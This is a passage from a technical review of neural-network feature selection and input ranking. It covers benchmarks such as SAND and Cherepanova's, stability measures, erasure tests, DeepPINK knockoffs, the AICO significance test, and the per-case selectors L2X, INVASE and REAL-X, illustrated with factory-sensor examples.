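| Jet engines, six operating conditions | 14 | 14 | 14 (all methods) |
| Gas plant | 10 | 8 | 8 (mutual information, random forest) |

The two figures for the bearing data, 29 and 63 inputs, come from different networks, so they don't show which ranking is better. The researchers used masking to test both rankings, but they tested their layer's ranking on the network that contained the layer and ReliefF's on a network trained without it. The network with the layer had learned to give its low-ranked inputs small weights, so masking them could do little harm. Nothing in the other network's training discouraged it from relying on inputs that ReliefF ranked low. The result shows that the network with the layer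 can run on 29 inputs. Comparing the rankings fairly would require training new networks on the top 29 inputs from each.

Masking may also explain why no method could drop a single input from the jet engines with six operating conditions. The published score implies that the layer's relative performance with 13 or fewer inputs averaged about 0.05, meaning errors around twenty times the baseline's. Figueroa Barraza and colleagues suggest that different inputs matter under different conditions, so no single ranking fits them all, and that separate models might work better. That could explain a poor ranking, but hardly such a large error from losing one sensor. When an engine changes its operating condition, many readings shift together, and a network has to subtract one from another to detect the wear. Suppose it calculates 10·(*x*₁ − *x*₂) from two readings that each have a variance of 1 but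 rarely differ by more than 0.2. Setting *x*₂ to zero leaves 10·*x*₁, and the squared error is then about a hundred times the variance of the original result. A network retrained without *x*₂ would lose only the information in the difference. The masked results therefore don't show how many of the 14 sensors a retrained network would need.

The rule also permits very different losses in different tasks. On the bearing data, the network with 29 inputs had 96% of the baseline's F1 score. If the baseline is right about 99% of the time, the smaller network is right about 95% of the time and makes five times as many mistakes. In regression, the rule allows the squared error to rise by only about 5%. For the gas plant, cutting the inputs from ten to eight raised the error by 0.9%. A margin fixed in advance, in units that matter to the factory, is a better criterion than a fixed percentage of the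 maximum.

### Gains and losses on nine data sets

Pad and colleagues report accuracy on nine data sets, both with all inputs and after selection, averaged over ten runs. They retrained the networks on the selected inputs for four rival methods, but not for SAND, their noise-adding layer.

| Data set | Inputs kept | All inputs | SAND | Four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse proteins | 60 of 77 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.983–0.988 |
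| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 60 of 784 | 0.978 | 0.962 | 0.930–0.963 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 60 of 784 | 0.878 | 0.836 | 0.828–0.836 |
| ISOLET (spoken letters) | 60 of 617 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.908–0.927 |
| COIL-20 (photographed objects) | 60 of 400 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.996–0.998 |
| Activity (human movement) | 60 of 561 | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.894–0.930 |
| Madelon (artificial) | 5 of 500 | 0.575 | 0.732 | 0.603–0.862 |
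| HAR70 (movement, plus 100 noise columns) | 6 of 106 | 0.890 | 0.897 | 0.901–0.910 |
| California house prices (error, lower is better) | 3 of 8 | 0.440 | 0.521 | 0.589–0.639 |

SAND loses little accuracy on the digits given how few inputs it keeps, but it still raised the share of misread digits from 2.2% to 3.8%. On the spoken letters, it raised the share of mistakes from 4.2% to 7.4%.

The two clear gains came from the data sets with many useless columns. Madelon has two classes, so an accuracy of 57.5% is only slightly better than guessing, and the network was evidently fitting noise. All five methods improved on it with five inputs, but their test accuracy ranged from 60% to 86%, so dropping inputs helped a great deal only when the method found the right five.

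The house-price data have few if any useless columns, since the eight inputs were chosen because they bear on the price. Dropping five of them raised the error by 18% with SAND and by at least 34% with the other methods. The errors of two of the other methods had a standard deviation of 0.097 over the ten runs, compared with 0.027 for SAND, so those two probably selected a poor set of three inputs in some runs.

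Some of the accuracy that seems to be lost by dropping inputs is therefore lost by choosing the wrong ones to keep. Zimmer, Okanovic and Hoefler (2024) give another example from the handwritten digits in *EntryPrune*. Their method repeatedly brings random candidate inputs into a network and keeps those that cause the largest changes soon after they enter. They then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes, on only the selected pixels. Averaged over the different numbers of pixels kept, the classifier was right on 96.3% of the digits, compared with 94.3% for the best earlier method. Any measured loss of accuracy is an estimate for the inputs a method found, and a better set might lose less.

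### The benchmark of 2023

When Cherepanova and colleagues published their benchmark in 2023, most comparisons of selection methods used older types of models or artificial data. They took 12 real data sets, eight for classification and four for regression, and added three kinds of extra inputs:

- random noise
- corrupted inputs, which are copies of the original inputs with noise added
- second-order inputs, which are products of two original inputs

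The extra inputs made up 50% or 75% of the total. Each method ranked all the inputs, and the researchers trained new networks on the top *k*, where *k* was the number of original inputs. They tuned the selection methods and the networks together on validation data, and averaged the test results over ten random starting points. They ranked the methods on each data set, including "no selection", and averaged the ranks. In the table, 1 is the best possible rank, and the univariate test is a filter that scores each input by itself.

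| Extra inputs | Network | No selection | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% random | Plain | 8.08 | 2.33 (XGBoost, Deep Lasso) | 5.91 (lasso) |
| 75% random | Plain | 7.41 | 2.08 (XGBoost) | 4.75 (LassoNet) |
| 50% random | Transformer | 6.58 | 1.75 (random forest) | 6.33 (lasso) |
| 50% corrupted | Plain | 8.00 | 2.58 (Deep Lasso) | 7.33 (univariate test) |
| 75% corrupted | Plain | 7.58 | 1.42 (Deep Lasso) | 7.50 (univariate test) |
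| 50% corrupted | Transformer | 6.08 | 2.42 (XGBoost) | 6.42 (lasso) |
| 50% second-order | Plain | 4.50 | 2.67 (Deep Lasso) | 6.58 (univariate test) |
| 75% second-order | Plain | 4.92 | 2.17 (Deep Lasso) | 7.25 (univariate test) |
| 50% second-order | Transformer | 4.08 | 2.41 (Deep Lasso) | 6.25 (univariate test) |

When some inputs were random noise, every selection method had a better average rank than no selection. The gain was smaller for transformers, which are less affected by noise. On a product-classification data set with half its columns random, the best selection method raised accuracy from 0.773 to 0.808 for the plain network and from 0.813 to 0.820 for the transformer.

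The results were different for second-order inputs, because products of inputs can carry useful information. In each of the three tests with these inputs, at least two selection methods ranked below no selection. The worst failures occurred when 75% of the inputs were second-order. On ALOI, a collection of object images, the plain network had an accuracy of 0.952 with all the columns and 0.459 with those that XGBoost ranked highest. Deep Lasso's selection gave 0.959, so a better choice of columns avoided the loss. On Covertype, a dataset on forest types, selecting columns with the univariate test cut accuracy from 0.969 to 0.488.

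Average ranks don't show these failures. In the test where XGBoost halved the accuracy on ALOI, its average rank was 5.00, almost the same as the 4.92 for no selection. A method that usually helps slightly but occasionally causes a large loss of accuracy can still have a decent average rank, so an engineer should always compare the result with a network that keeps every input.

The benchmark tests how well methods undo the artificial addition of inputs to a data set. Each method kept as many inputs as the data set originally had, so the results do not show how much accuracy is lost by keeping fewer. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) objects that the researchers tuned random forests and XGBoost over narrower ranges of settings than earlier studies had, which may have weakened the tree-based rankings. It also objects that the benchmark used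 these models only to choose inputs, not to make predictions. This second objection would matter if the benchmark claimed that neural networks predict better than trees, but it only compares ways of choosing inputs for a neural network.

### What newer studies add

Ebiele and colleagues examined 28 prominent studies of filters published between 1994 and 2025. On average, the new methods beat all their rivals on 78% of the data sets. Only six of the studies also compared the selected inputs with the full set, and in those the selected inputs did better on 74% of the data sets. The 74% figure probably overstates how often selection helps, because Ebiele and colleagues counted each study's most successful configuration, and the original researchers could choose the number of inputs that gave the best result.

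Schäfer and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2026, with 15 selection methods, 71 real data sets and five kinds of predictive model. They compared each method with a random choice of the same number of inputs. Random-forest importance reduced errors the most, by 26% on average, and a simple univariate test reduced them by 23%. None of the 15 methods was a neural selection layer. A given method's improvement over random choice differed by at most 5.4 percentage points between predictive models. With one of the strongest models, the improvement differed by 15.8 points between methods, so a powerful model could not compensate for a poor choice of inputs.

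The benchmark's design happens to provide some rare evidence of how dropping inputs affects performance on real data. Backward elimination, which starts with all the inputs and removes them one at a time, ran out of time in 47% of its runs. The researchers normally cut its unfinished lists to the required length at random, which gave an average improvement of 10%. When they let it keep the extra inputs, the improvement rose to 28%, higher than that of any other method. Schäfer and colleagues rightly discount this result because it breaks the benchmark's rules. But it also means that, on these data sets, keeping more inputs helped more than using the best method to choose a few.

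### When dropping inputs helps and when it hurts

Dropping an input can make predictions better or worse, as linear regression shows. With *m* training records and noise of variance σ², estimating one more weight adds roughly σ²/*m* to the expected squared error on new records, if *m* is much larger than the number of inputs. An input is worth keeping if its information lowers the error by more than that. Suppose σ² = 1 and an input's information lowers the error by 0.02. With 1,000 records, the input is worth keeping because estimating its weight adds only 0.001. With 40 records, estimating the weight adds 0.025, so the predictions are better without the input. One useless input barely raises the error when there are 1,000 records, but a hundred raise it by about 11%.

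Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, but the same two effects explain most of the results. Selection improved accuracy on Madelon, HAR70 and the 2023 data sets with added noise, where useless columns made up half or more of the inputs. It lost little accuracy on the mouse proteins and the photographed objects, where the kept inputs seem to have contained nearly all the information in the rest. It reduced accuracy on the house prices, where each input contained useful information that the others didn't.

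Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL, the newest models for tables of data, gain even less from selection. They are trained in advance on many tables. For a new task, they take the training records and the case to be predicted as input, without adjusting their weights. Testing a shorter list of inputs therefore only requires removing columns from the table, so plotting accuracy against the number of inputs takes no training runs, compared with dozens for an ordinary network.

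*Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of TabPFN and TabICL on 13 small data sets with 4 to 41 inputs. It tried three ways of selecting inputs and one way of combining them into fewer columns. In classification, the median effect on the newest versions was zero, with gains in 5 of 31 cases for TabPFN and 6 of 31 for TabICL. In regression, the median error rose by just under 1%, and neither model improved in any of its 20 cases. Some of the zeros may come from filters that found nothing to remove. For example, on a data set on aircraft wing noise, the filter for correlated inputs left every result unchanged.

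That data set has only five inputs, and the methods that removed any made predictions much less accurate. With TabPFN's newest version, the typical error rose from 1.01 to 1.99 when a supervised method chose the inputs, and to 2.67 when a filter dropped those that varied least. Even the strongest model could not reconstruct the missing measurements. Wu and colleagues limit their conclusions to small data sets like these, so their results do not show whether foundation models would benefit from selection among thousands of genes.

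An engineer with a few well-chosen sensors should therefore expect to lose accuracy by dropping any of them, and needs a reason to do so, such as the sensor's price. If the aim is only a shorter explanation, the network can keep all its inputs while the report to the maintenance staff lists the three most important.

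## Checking that the ranking is right

A factory that uses a ranking to pick three of its five sensors can measure how well the smaller network predicts, but good predictions do not prove that the ranking was right. If two of the sensors are thermometers that always agree, either one can rank first without changing the network's accuracy. A jointly trained layer adds to the problem, because networks that make identical predictions can have different weights in that layer.

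Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no better ranking method can get around this. They consider three properties that a ranking might have:

- It is faithful to a network if it places one input above another whenever the network relies on it more.
- It is stable if the same order applies to every network that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties.

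Suppose one network relies more on the first thermometer and another relies more on the second. A complete ranking has to put one thermometer higher, say the first, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both networks. The ranking is then not faithful to the second network, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful at once. Such pairs of networks always exist when two inputs are statistically interchangeable, because swapping the two inputs' connections in any network gives another with the same expected accuracy and the opposite order of importance. If training also treats the two inputs alike, a retrained network will reverse their order about half the time.

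Useful rankings are still possible under the theorem. An auditor studying one finished network can give up stability, because the ranking only has to be right for that network. Someone who wants to know which of a factory's sensors matter in general can give up completeness and accept a tie between the thermometers.

### Recovery on data with a known answer

In artificial data, researchers decide which inputs determine the outcome, so they can count how many of them a method finds. They use two measures:

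share of relevant inputs found = (relevant inputs selected) / (all relevant inputs)

share of selected inputs that are relevant = (relevant inputs selected) / (all selected inputs)

If 30 of 100 inputs are relevant and a method selects 40 inputs, including 27 of the relevant ones, its recall is 0.90 (27/30) and its precision is 0.68 (27/40). Selecting all 100 inputs would raise recall to 1 but lower precision to 0.30. The two measures are equal when the method selects exactly as many inputs as there are relevant ones.

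In *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023) tested 20 methods on five artificial data sets with 1,000 records each. They added increasing numbers of decoys (random inputs unrelated to the outcome) to four of the sets, up to a total of 2,048 inputs. In RING, the first two inputs are the coordinates of a point in a square, and the record is positive if the point lies inside a ring. In XOR, the record is positive if exactly one of the first two inputs is above 0.5. The third set combines both rules, and the fourth adds a rule based on the noisy sum of two more inputs.

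The table shows the percentage of the top k ranked inputs that are relevant, where k is the number of relevant inputs, averaged over all the sizes tested. CancelOut is a layer with one weight per input, much like the feature-selection layer. Saliency maps use the slope of the network's output with respect to each input. The mRMR filter selects informative inputs that do not repeat each other. The last row gives the calculated score for a random order.

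| Method | RING | XOR | RING + XOR | RING + XOR + SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |
| mRMR | 100 | 12.5 | 81.7 | 74.7 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| CancelOut with sigmoid | 21.2 | 67.4 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Saliency maps | 25.8 | 53.8 | 35.0 | 56.1 |
| CancelOut with softmax | 14.4 | 22.0 | 18.8 | 30.0 |
| DeepPINK | 17.4 | 17.4 | 20.4 | 28.1 |
| Random order | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 |

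The random order scores as high as 18% because the average includes the trivial case without decoys. CancelOut with softmax and DeepPINK did little or no better than chance. LassoNet found both XOR inputs whenever there were at most 512 inputs in total. Since its average over the 11 sizes is exactly 9/11, it must have found neither when there were 1,024 or 2,048.

On RING, the neural networks' predictions were close to guessing once there were more than 32 inputs. A network that has not learned the pattern cannot correctly rank the inputs behind it, so accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for a correct ranking. The random forest had an easier task because each RING input carries some information by itself. In XOR, splitting the records by one relevant input does not separate the classes, so the rule a decision tree uses to choose its first split does not favor that input.

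The fifth data set contains seven causes of the outcome and many inputs that are merely correlated with it. The best method, SHAP applied to a random forest, placed only two of the seven causes in its top seven.

In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) revised the experiments and added 11 real data sets. They again concluded that the neural methods were "still far from being reliable" when a few relevant inputs are hidden among many irrelevant ones. On the real data, random forests had the best average rank, followed by LassoNet. But the researchers judged each method by training a random forest on the inputs it selected, which may have favoured inputs that suit random forests. The revision also shows how much a score can depend on the settings. DeepPINK found none of the seven causes in the 2023 version, and its predictions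 were no better than guessing. In the 2024 version, it found one cause on average and scored 0.70 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer simulation to compare LassoNet and another neural method, Deep Feature Selection (DFS), with a new method that selects inputs without training a network. When the inputs are independent and standard normal, the new method multiplies the outcome *y* by each pair of inputs and averages the product over the records. If *y* = *x*₁·*x*₂, neither input is correlated with the outcome, but the average of *y*·*x*₁·*x*₂ is about 1, which shows that the pair is relevant. Averages that include an irrelevant input are close to zero.

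Each simulated outcome depended on five inputs. Du and colleagues first varied the number of records from 100 to 5,000, with 200 inputs in total. The new method did well with few records, and DFS caught up as the number of records increased. Du and colleagues then raised the number of inputs from 200 to 1,000, with 2,000 records. LassoNet was almost perfect on the simplest outcome, built from squares, but deteriorated on the other four as the number of inputs increased.

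The comparison favours the new method in two ways. The method ranks inputs using averages that measure curvature, so it would miss an input with a purely straight-line effect. However, all five simulated outcomes are strongly curved. Du and colleagues also ran LassoNet and DFS with default settings, and they acknowledge that tuning might have improved both.

The reported error rate is the share of irrelevant inputs that each method wrongly selects. When there are many inputs, a low rate can still mean many false selections. With five relevant inputs among 1,000, an error rate of 5% means about 50 false selections. Even if the method also found all five relevant inputs, only about 9% of its selections would be correct.

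The best evidence on the feature-selection layers comes from SynthA, the artificial data set with 30 informative inputs among 100. Suwa and colleagues counted how many of the top 30 inputs in each ranking were informative. The jointly trained layer scored 1.0, meaning all 30, and the post-hoc layer scored 0.906, or about 27. Five attribution methods, which score the inputs of a finished network for each prediction, reached 0.96 to 0.99. One of them, Integrated Gradients, adds up the network's slopes along a path from a neutral input to the actual one.

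The post-hoc layer and the attribution methods explained the same baseline networks, so differences between networks cannot account for the layer's lower score. The L1 penalty may be responsible, because it can push an informative input's weight to zero when other inputs can replace it, which lets noise inputs into the top 30. The data set also matters. When Suwa and colleagues applied the post-hoc layer to TabPFN, it found 29 of the 30 inputs, as many as SHAP did. The jointly trained layer scored perfectly, but it does not help someone who has to explain an existing network.

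### Stability from one run to the next

Nobody knows the full list of relevant genes in the liver data. A researcher can still check whether a ranking survives a small change in the training records or a new random starting point. Suppose two training runs give six motor sensors these weights:

| Sensor | Weight in run 1 | Rank in run 1 | Weight in run 2 | Rank in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
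| Temperature | 0.80 | 2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Current | 0.04 | 3 | 0.01 | 6 |
| Humidity | 0.03 | 4 | 0.02 | 5 |
| Voltage | 0.02 | 5 | 0.03 | 4 |
| Sound level | 0.01 | 6 | 0.04 | 3 |

Three common measures give different impressions of these runs:

- Jaccard overlap is the number of inputs that appear in both top lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 2/2 = 1 for the top two sensors and 2/4 = 0.5 for the top three.
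- Pearson correlation compares the weights. It is 0.99 here, because vibration and temperature have large weights in both runs and the other four are close to zero.
- Spearman correlation compares the ranks. If *d* is the difference between an input's two ranks and *n* the number of inputs, it equals 1 − 6·(sum of *d*²)/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). Here this is 1 − 6·22/210 = 0.37.

All three measures equal 1 for perfect agreement. Spearman correlation is low in the example because it gives the order of the four weakest sensors as much influence as the order of the strongest. This effect grows with the number of irrelevant inputs. On the XOR data, every method in the study by Suwa and colleagues ranked the same two inputs highest in every run, but the Spearman correlations were near zero. The other 48 inputs had no meaningful order, and if their order is random, the expected correlation is about 0.12.

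For the liver data, Suwa and colleagues calculated the Jaccard overlap for the top 100 of the 22,284 genes.

| Method | Jaccard | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc layer | 0.472 | 0.090 | 0.832 |
| Jointly trained layer | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.454 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.263 | 0.649 | 0.739 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.122 | 0.599 | 0.666 |

The low Spearman values for the two layers are less serious than they look, because they mostly reflect the order of genes outside the top 100. If a layer put the same 100 genes on top every time but ordered the other 22,184 at random, the correlation would be only about 0.013. The Jaccard overlap is more useful to a biologist who wants 100 genes for laboratory tests, since the order of the rest doesn't matter.

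An overlap of 0.472 means that two runs share about 64 of their top 100 genes, and an overlap of 0.174 means about 30. Two random lists would share fewer than one gene on average, so both layers detect something repeatable. But each run left out a different fifteenth of the 43 training samples, or about three, so any two runs shared all but about three of the samples they trained on. Even with so little change in the data, the jointly trained layer replaced about 70 of its top 100 genes. Such a list needs further evidence before it can be treated as a finding about liver cancer.

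The attribution methods ranked the whole set of genes more consistently, but part of this agreement may not reflect relevance. Integrated Gradients multiplies the network's gradients by the size of each gene's reading, so unless the readings are standardised, genes with high readings can rank high in every run.

The two layers ranked in the opposite order on SynthA, where the jointly trained layer had a Jaccard overlap of 1.000 for its top 30 and the post-hoc layer had 0.759, the lowest of all the methods. On the breast data, both layers were less stable by every measure. Suwa and colleagues suggest that this is because those data have six classes, and a single weight per gene cannot show that a gene matters for only one class.

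Stability does not prove a ranking right either, since an alphabetical list of the inputs is stable. Instability is more informative, because the engineer can use it to see which parts of the order to ignore. Caraker and colleagues recommend training several models and averaging the importance scores. If the difference between two inputs' scores has mean Δ and standard deviation σ across models, they recommend about 2.71·σ²/Δ² models. When σ is twice Δ, that is 11 models, which leaves roughly a 5% chance that the average still has the two inputs in the wrong order. For interchangeable inputs, Δ is zero and no number of models is enough, so they should be ranked as tied.

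### Erasing the top inputs

An erasure test checks a ranking against the network by masking the top-ranked inputs and measuring how much worse the network's predictions become. Suwa and colleagues did this with their baseline networks, setting more and more of the top inputs to zero. Performance had fallen significantly after they masked the top 2 inputs for XOR, the top 30 for SynthA and the top 2,000 for the spam data.

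The rankings from all the methods produced similar declines, even the post-hoc layer's ranking on SynthA, which had about three irrelevant inputs in its top 30. The test was too coarse to reveal them. The spam result is even weaker evidence, because the 2,000 masked words are two thirds of all the inputs, and masking a random two thirds might have done as much damage. An engineer who uses erasure should also mask the same number of inputs chosen at random, and the same number from the bottom of the ranking. If the ranking is right, masking the top inputs should do much more damage than either.

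A more basic objection is that masked records can look unlike anything in the training data. Suppose both thermometers on a hot bearing give high readings, and the engineer replaces one reading with that thermometer's average. Each value is normal by itself, but the combination never occurred in training, so the network's output may be arbitrary. The fall in performance then reflects both the lost information and the unfamiliar data. Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2026), in *AICO*, acknowledge this risk for their own masking method.

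The leave-out-covariates test (LOCO) avoids the strange data by retraining. It removes one input, trains a new network on the others and compares the two networks' prediction errors. But the new network is not the one the auditor wanted to check. Removing one thermometer also doesn't increase the error while the other remains, so both can end up at the bottom of the ranking unless the engineer removes them together.

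As a compromise, Giesecke and colleagues suggest replacing the masked reading with a value from similar records. A hot bearing would then keep a high temperature reading. The combination of readings stays realistic and the network doesn't change, but two thermometers that always agree would again both appear unimportant.

### Knockoff copies

With real data, the engineer does not know which inputs are irrelevant, but can add some that certainly are. Columns of random numbers are too weak a comparison, because an input like humidity could outscore them just by being correlated with temperature, even if it adds nothing to the prediction. A better comparison is a knockoff, an artificial copy of an input that keeps its correlations with the other inputs but contains no additional information about the outcome.

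Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *DeepPINK*, build knockoffs into a neural network in five steps:

1. Make a knockoff of every input from the input data alone, without looking at the outcome. Exchanging any of the inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
2. Place a layer before the network that combines each input *x* with its knockoff *x̃* into one value, *z*·*x* + *z̃*·*x̃*. Both weights start out equal.
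3. Train the layer together with the rest of the network.
4. Multiply *z* and *z̃* by the combined weights that lead from the pair to the output. The results, *Z* and *Z̃*, are the importance of the input and of its knockoff. Calculate *W* = *Z*² − *Z̃*².
5. Find the smallest threshold *t* for which (1 + number of inputs with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of inputs with *W* ≥ *t*) is at most *q*. Select the inputs with *W* ≥ *t*.

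The number *q* is the false discovery rate the engineer accepts, meaning the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those selected. An irrelevant input and its knockoff are interchangeable, so its *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many irrelevant inputs have strongly positive ones. Suppose *q* is 0.2, 12 inputs have a *W* above the threshold, and one has a *W* at least that far below zero. The ratio is (1 + 1)/12 = 0.17, which is below *q*, so the engineer can select all 12.

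Because of the 1 in the numerator, the method with *q* = 0.2 must select at least five inputs or none. For a motor with five sensors, it can only select all of them or none, so knockoffs are more useful for long lists of inputs, such as genes.

Knockoffs also work less well when inputs are strongly correlated. When the inputs are independent, a knockoff is a new random draw from the same distribution. But if two normally distributed inputs have a correlation of 0.95 and the method treats them equally, each knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.9 with its original, so the original can hardly outperform it. If two thermometers always give identical readings, their knockoffs equal the originals and the method cannot select either.

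Lu and colleagues tested DeepPINK with 1,000 simulated records and *q* = 0.2. In the table, the outcome is half the cube of a weighted sum of 10 relevant inputs, plus noise. The plain network received the inputs and knockoffs side by side, without the pairing layer. The results are averages over 20 repetitions.

| Inputs | DeepPINK: false discovery rate | DeepPINK: relevant inputs found | Plain network: false discovery rate | Plain network: relevant inputs found |
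|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 98% | 0.17 | 89% |
| 200 | 0.04 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 100% | 0.04 | 16% |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 | 31% |

The plain network made few false discoveries mostly because it made few discoveries of any kind. Lu and colleagues explain that the pairing layer makes each input compete directly with its own knockoff, and that nothing in the plain network does this.

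These results are much better than DeepPINK's scores in the benchmark of Passemiers and colleagues. The fourth step, which multiplies the weights as if the network had no activation functions, may explain part of the difference. This works when the outcome rises or falls steadily with a weighted sum, as in the simulation. But a network can calculate an input's distance from zero as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and the combined weight is then 1 − 1 = 0. The input would get no importance although the output depends on it entirely. This kind of cancellation is a risk with rules such as RING, where the distance from a centre matters.

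### A significance test for a finished network

AICO, Giesecke and colleagues' method, needs neither knockoffs nor retraining. The engineer masks one input in every test record, usually with its average from the training data, and calculates how much the loss changes for each record. If the input improves the network's predictions, masking it should raise the loss for more than half of the records. If it doesn't, a rise should be no more likely than heads in a coin toss. Suppose masking raises the loss for 61 of 100 records. The probability of at least 61 heads in 100 fair coin tosses is about 0.018, so the input is significant at the 5% level.

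This sign test works with any type of model, but it requires independent test records, and multiple readings from the same motor are not independent. It can also miss an input that matters only in rare cases. If a smoke detector affects the prediction for 2% of motors, masking it changes nothing for the other 98%, and the count stays far below half. An engineer who tests 100 irrelevant inputs at the 5% level should expect up to five false positives, and can avoid most of them by dividing the 5% by the number of inputs.

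Giesecke and colleagues tested AICO on simulated data with 12 relevant and 7 irrelevant inputs. They ran ten trials, training networks on a million records and testing them on 500,000. At the 5% level, AICO found all 12 relevant inputs in every trial, with no false positives in 70 opportunities. LOCO also found all 12, with two false positives, but required training 19 additional networks per trial. Two knockoff methods (not DeepPINK) selected irrelevant inputs 8 and 21 times. With only 500 test records, AICO still found all the relevant inputs in every trial. These conditions were favourable because the networks explained more than 99% of the variation in the outcome, and any test can find less in a network that has learned less.

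When Giesecke and colleagues made an irrelevant input almost identical to a relevant one, AICO marked both as significant more often. The network may in fact use both inputs, even though only one affects the outcome.

AICO also ranks the inputs by the median change in loss. In the simulation, it ranked a yes/no input first, while eight other measures ranked it sixth or seventh. The choice of masking value explains much of the difference. AICO masks a yes/no input by switching it to the opposite value, which here changed the prediction by about 5 and the squared error by about 25. Masking it with its average of 0.5 would change the prediction by 2.5 and the squared error by about 6, about the same as for the input that AICO ranked sixth.

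A significant input can still have a small effect. Giesecke and colleagues applied AICO to a model that predicts credit card defaults from the records of 30,000 cardholders in Taiwan. Recent payment history mattered most. Sex, age and marital status were also significant, but their median effects were at least ten times smaller. A lender ranking inputs by size of effect might ignore them, but an auditor checking for discrimination would want to know that the model uses them.

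## Choosing different inputs for each prediction

A ranking for the whole data set can hide an input that matters only in some cases. This may be why no single ranking worked for the jet engines with six operating conditions. Similarly, one weight per gene could not show that a gene mattered for only one class of breast tumour.

Suppose the factory's motors run at two speeds. At high speed a worn bearing shakes the motor, so the vibration reading reveals wear. At low speed the shaking is too weak to measure, but the bearing still heats up. Speed is then a switch input, meaning its value determines which other inputs are useful. Diagnosing a fast motor requires speed and vibration, while diagnosing a slow one requires speed and temperature. If 95% of the records come from fast motors, a global ranking will put temperature near the bottom, even though it is the only sign of wear in the other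 5%. Per-case selection avoids this by choosing a separate set of inputs for each prediction.

### A selector and a predictor

LIME and SHAP also explain single predictions, but they repeat a long calculation for each one. The methods in this section train a network to do the choosing:

1. A selector network receives all the inputs for one case and gives each a score or probability.
2. The method uses these numbers to choose some inputs and replaces the others with zero or another marker.
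3. A predictor network receives the result and makes the prediction.
4. Training adjusts both networks to improve the predictions while limiting the number of chosen inputs.

After training, each new case takes one pass through the selector.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which explains an existing model by choosing *k* inputs per case. It looks for the choice that maximises the mutual information between the chosen inputs *x*ₛ and the model's output *y*:

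*I* = average of log [*p*(*x*ₛ, *y*) / (*p*(*x*ₛ)·*p*(*y*))].

Mutual information measures how much the chosen inputs reduce the uncertainty about the output. If a model labels half of all motors worn, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. If the chosen readings always make one of the two labels 90% likely, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

The formula equals the average of log *p*(*y* | *x*ₛ) plus a constant. Nobody knows this probability for every possible set of inputs, so L2X trains the predictor to estimate it. Errors in the estimate can only lower the average, so training both networks to increase the average raises a lower bound on the mutual information. In a test on movie reviews, Chen and colleagues gave the original model only the ten words L2X had chosen from each review. The model's prediction matched its prediction for the full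 review more than 90% of the time.

L2X needs the same *k* for every case. If slow motors required three readings and fast motors only two, no single *k* would suit both. *INVASE*, by Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, lets the number vary. Its selector gives each input a probability of being chosen, and training minimises the prediction loss plus λ times the number of chosen inputs. An input is therefore worth choosing if it lowers the loss by more than λ. Training tries out random selections and makes the successful ones more likely. A large loss may only mean that the case is difficult, so training compares it with the loss of a third network that receives every input. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), the main purpose of this third network is to reduce the noise in training.

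### How the choice can give away the answer

The selector receives all the inputs, so it can compute the answer and pass it to the predictor through its choice of inputs. This can happen in the XOR example, where there is a fault exactly when the valve and pump signals differ.

| Valve | Pump | Fault | Signal the predictor receives | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No | Pump: off | No fault |
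| Off | On | Yes | Valve: off | Fault |
| On | Off | Yes | Valve: on | Fault |
| On | On | No | Pump: on | No fault |

Neither signal predicts a fault on its own, so the values the predictor receives are useless. But the predictor can still be right every time by learning that a visible valve signal means a fault. A mechanic reading the explanation would conclude that one signal is enough for a diagnosis, when it takes both.

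The penalty on the number of inputs encourages this leakage. Choosing both signals incurs a penalty of 2λ, while the scheme in the table incurs λ. Showing the valve when there is a fault and nothing otherwise would reduce the average penalty to λ/2. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that if the inputs fully determine the class and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor never chooses more than one input per case. In the paper's experiment with handwritten digits, L2X chose a single pixel out of 784 and still reached 96.0% accuracy.

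They also prove that joint training can leave a switch input out of explanations. In the motor example, the selector can pass on vibration for fast motors and temperature for slow ones. The predictor can then infer the speed from the type of reading it receives, so speed never appears in an explanation even though it matters for every motor. In a medical example from Jethani and colleagues, the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. An explanation could then list the scan or the X-ray and leave out troponin.

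A feature-selection layer with fixed weights can't leak in this way, because it treats every case alike.

### Training the predictor on random selections

REAL-X, the remedy that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains the predictor separately. For every training record, it decides at random, with even odds, whether the predictor receives each input. Because the pattern of visible inputs is random, the predictor has to learn from the values themselves. The selector trains against this predictor, which never adapts to the selector's choices.

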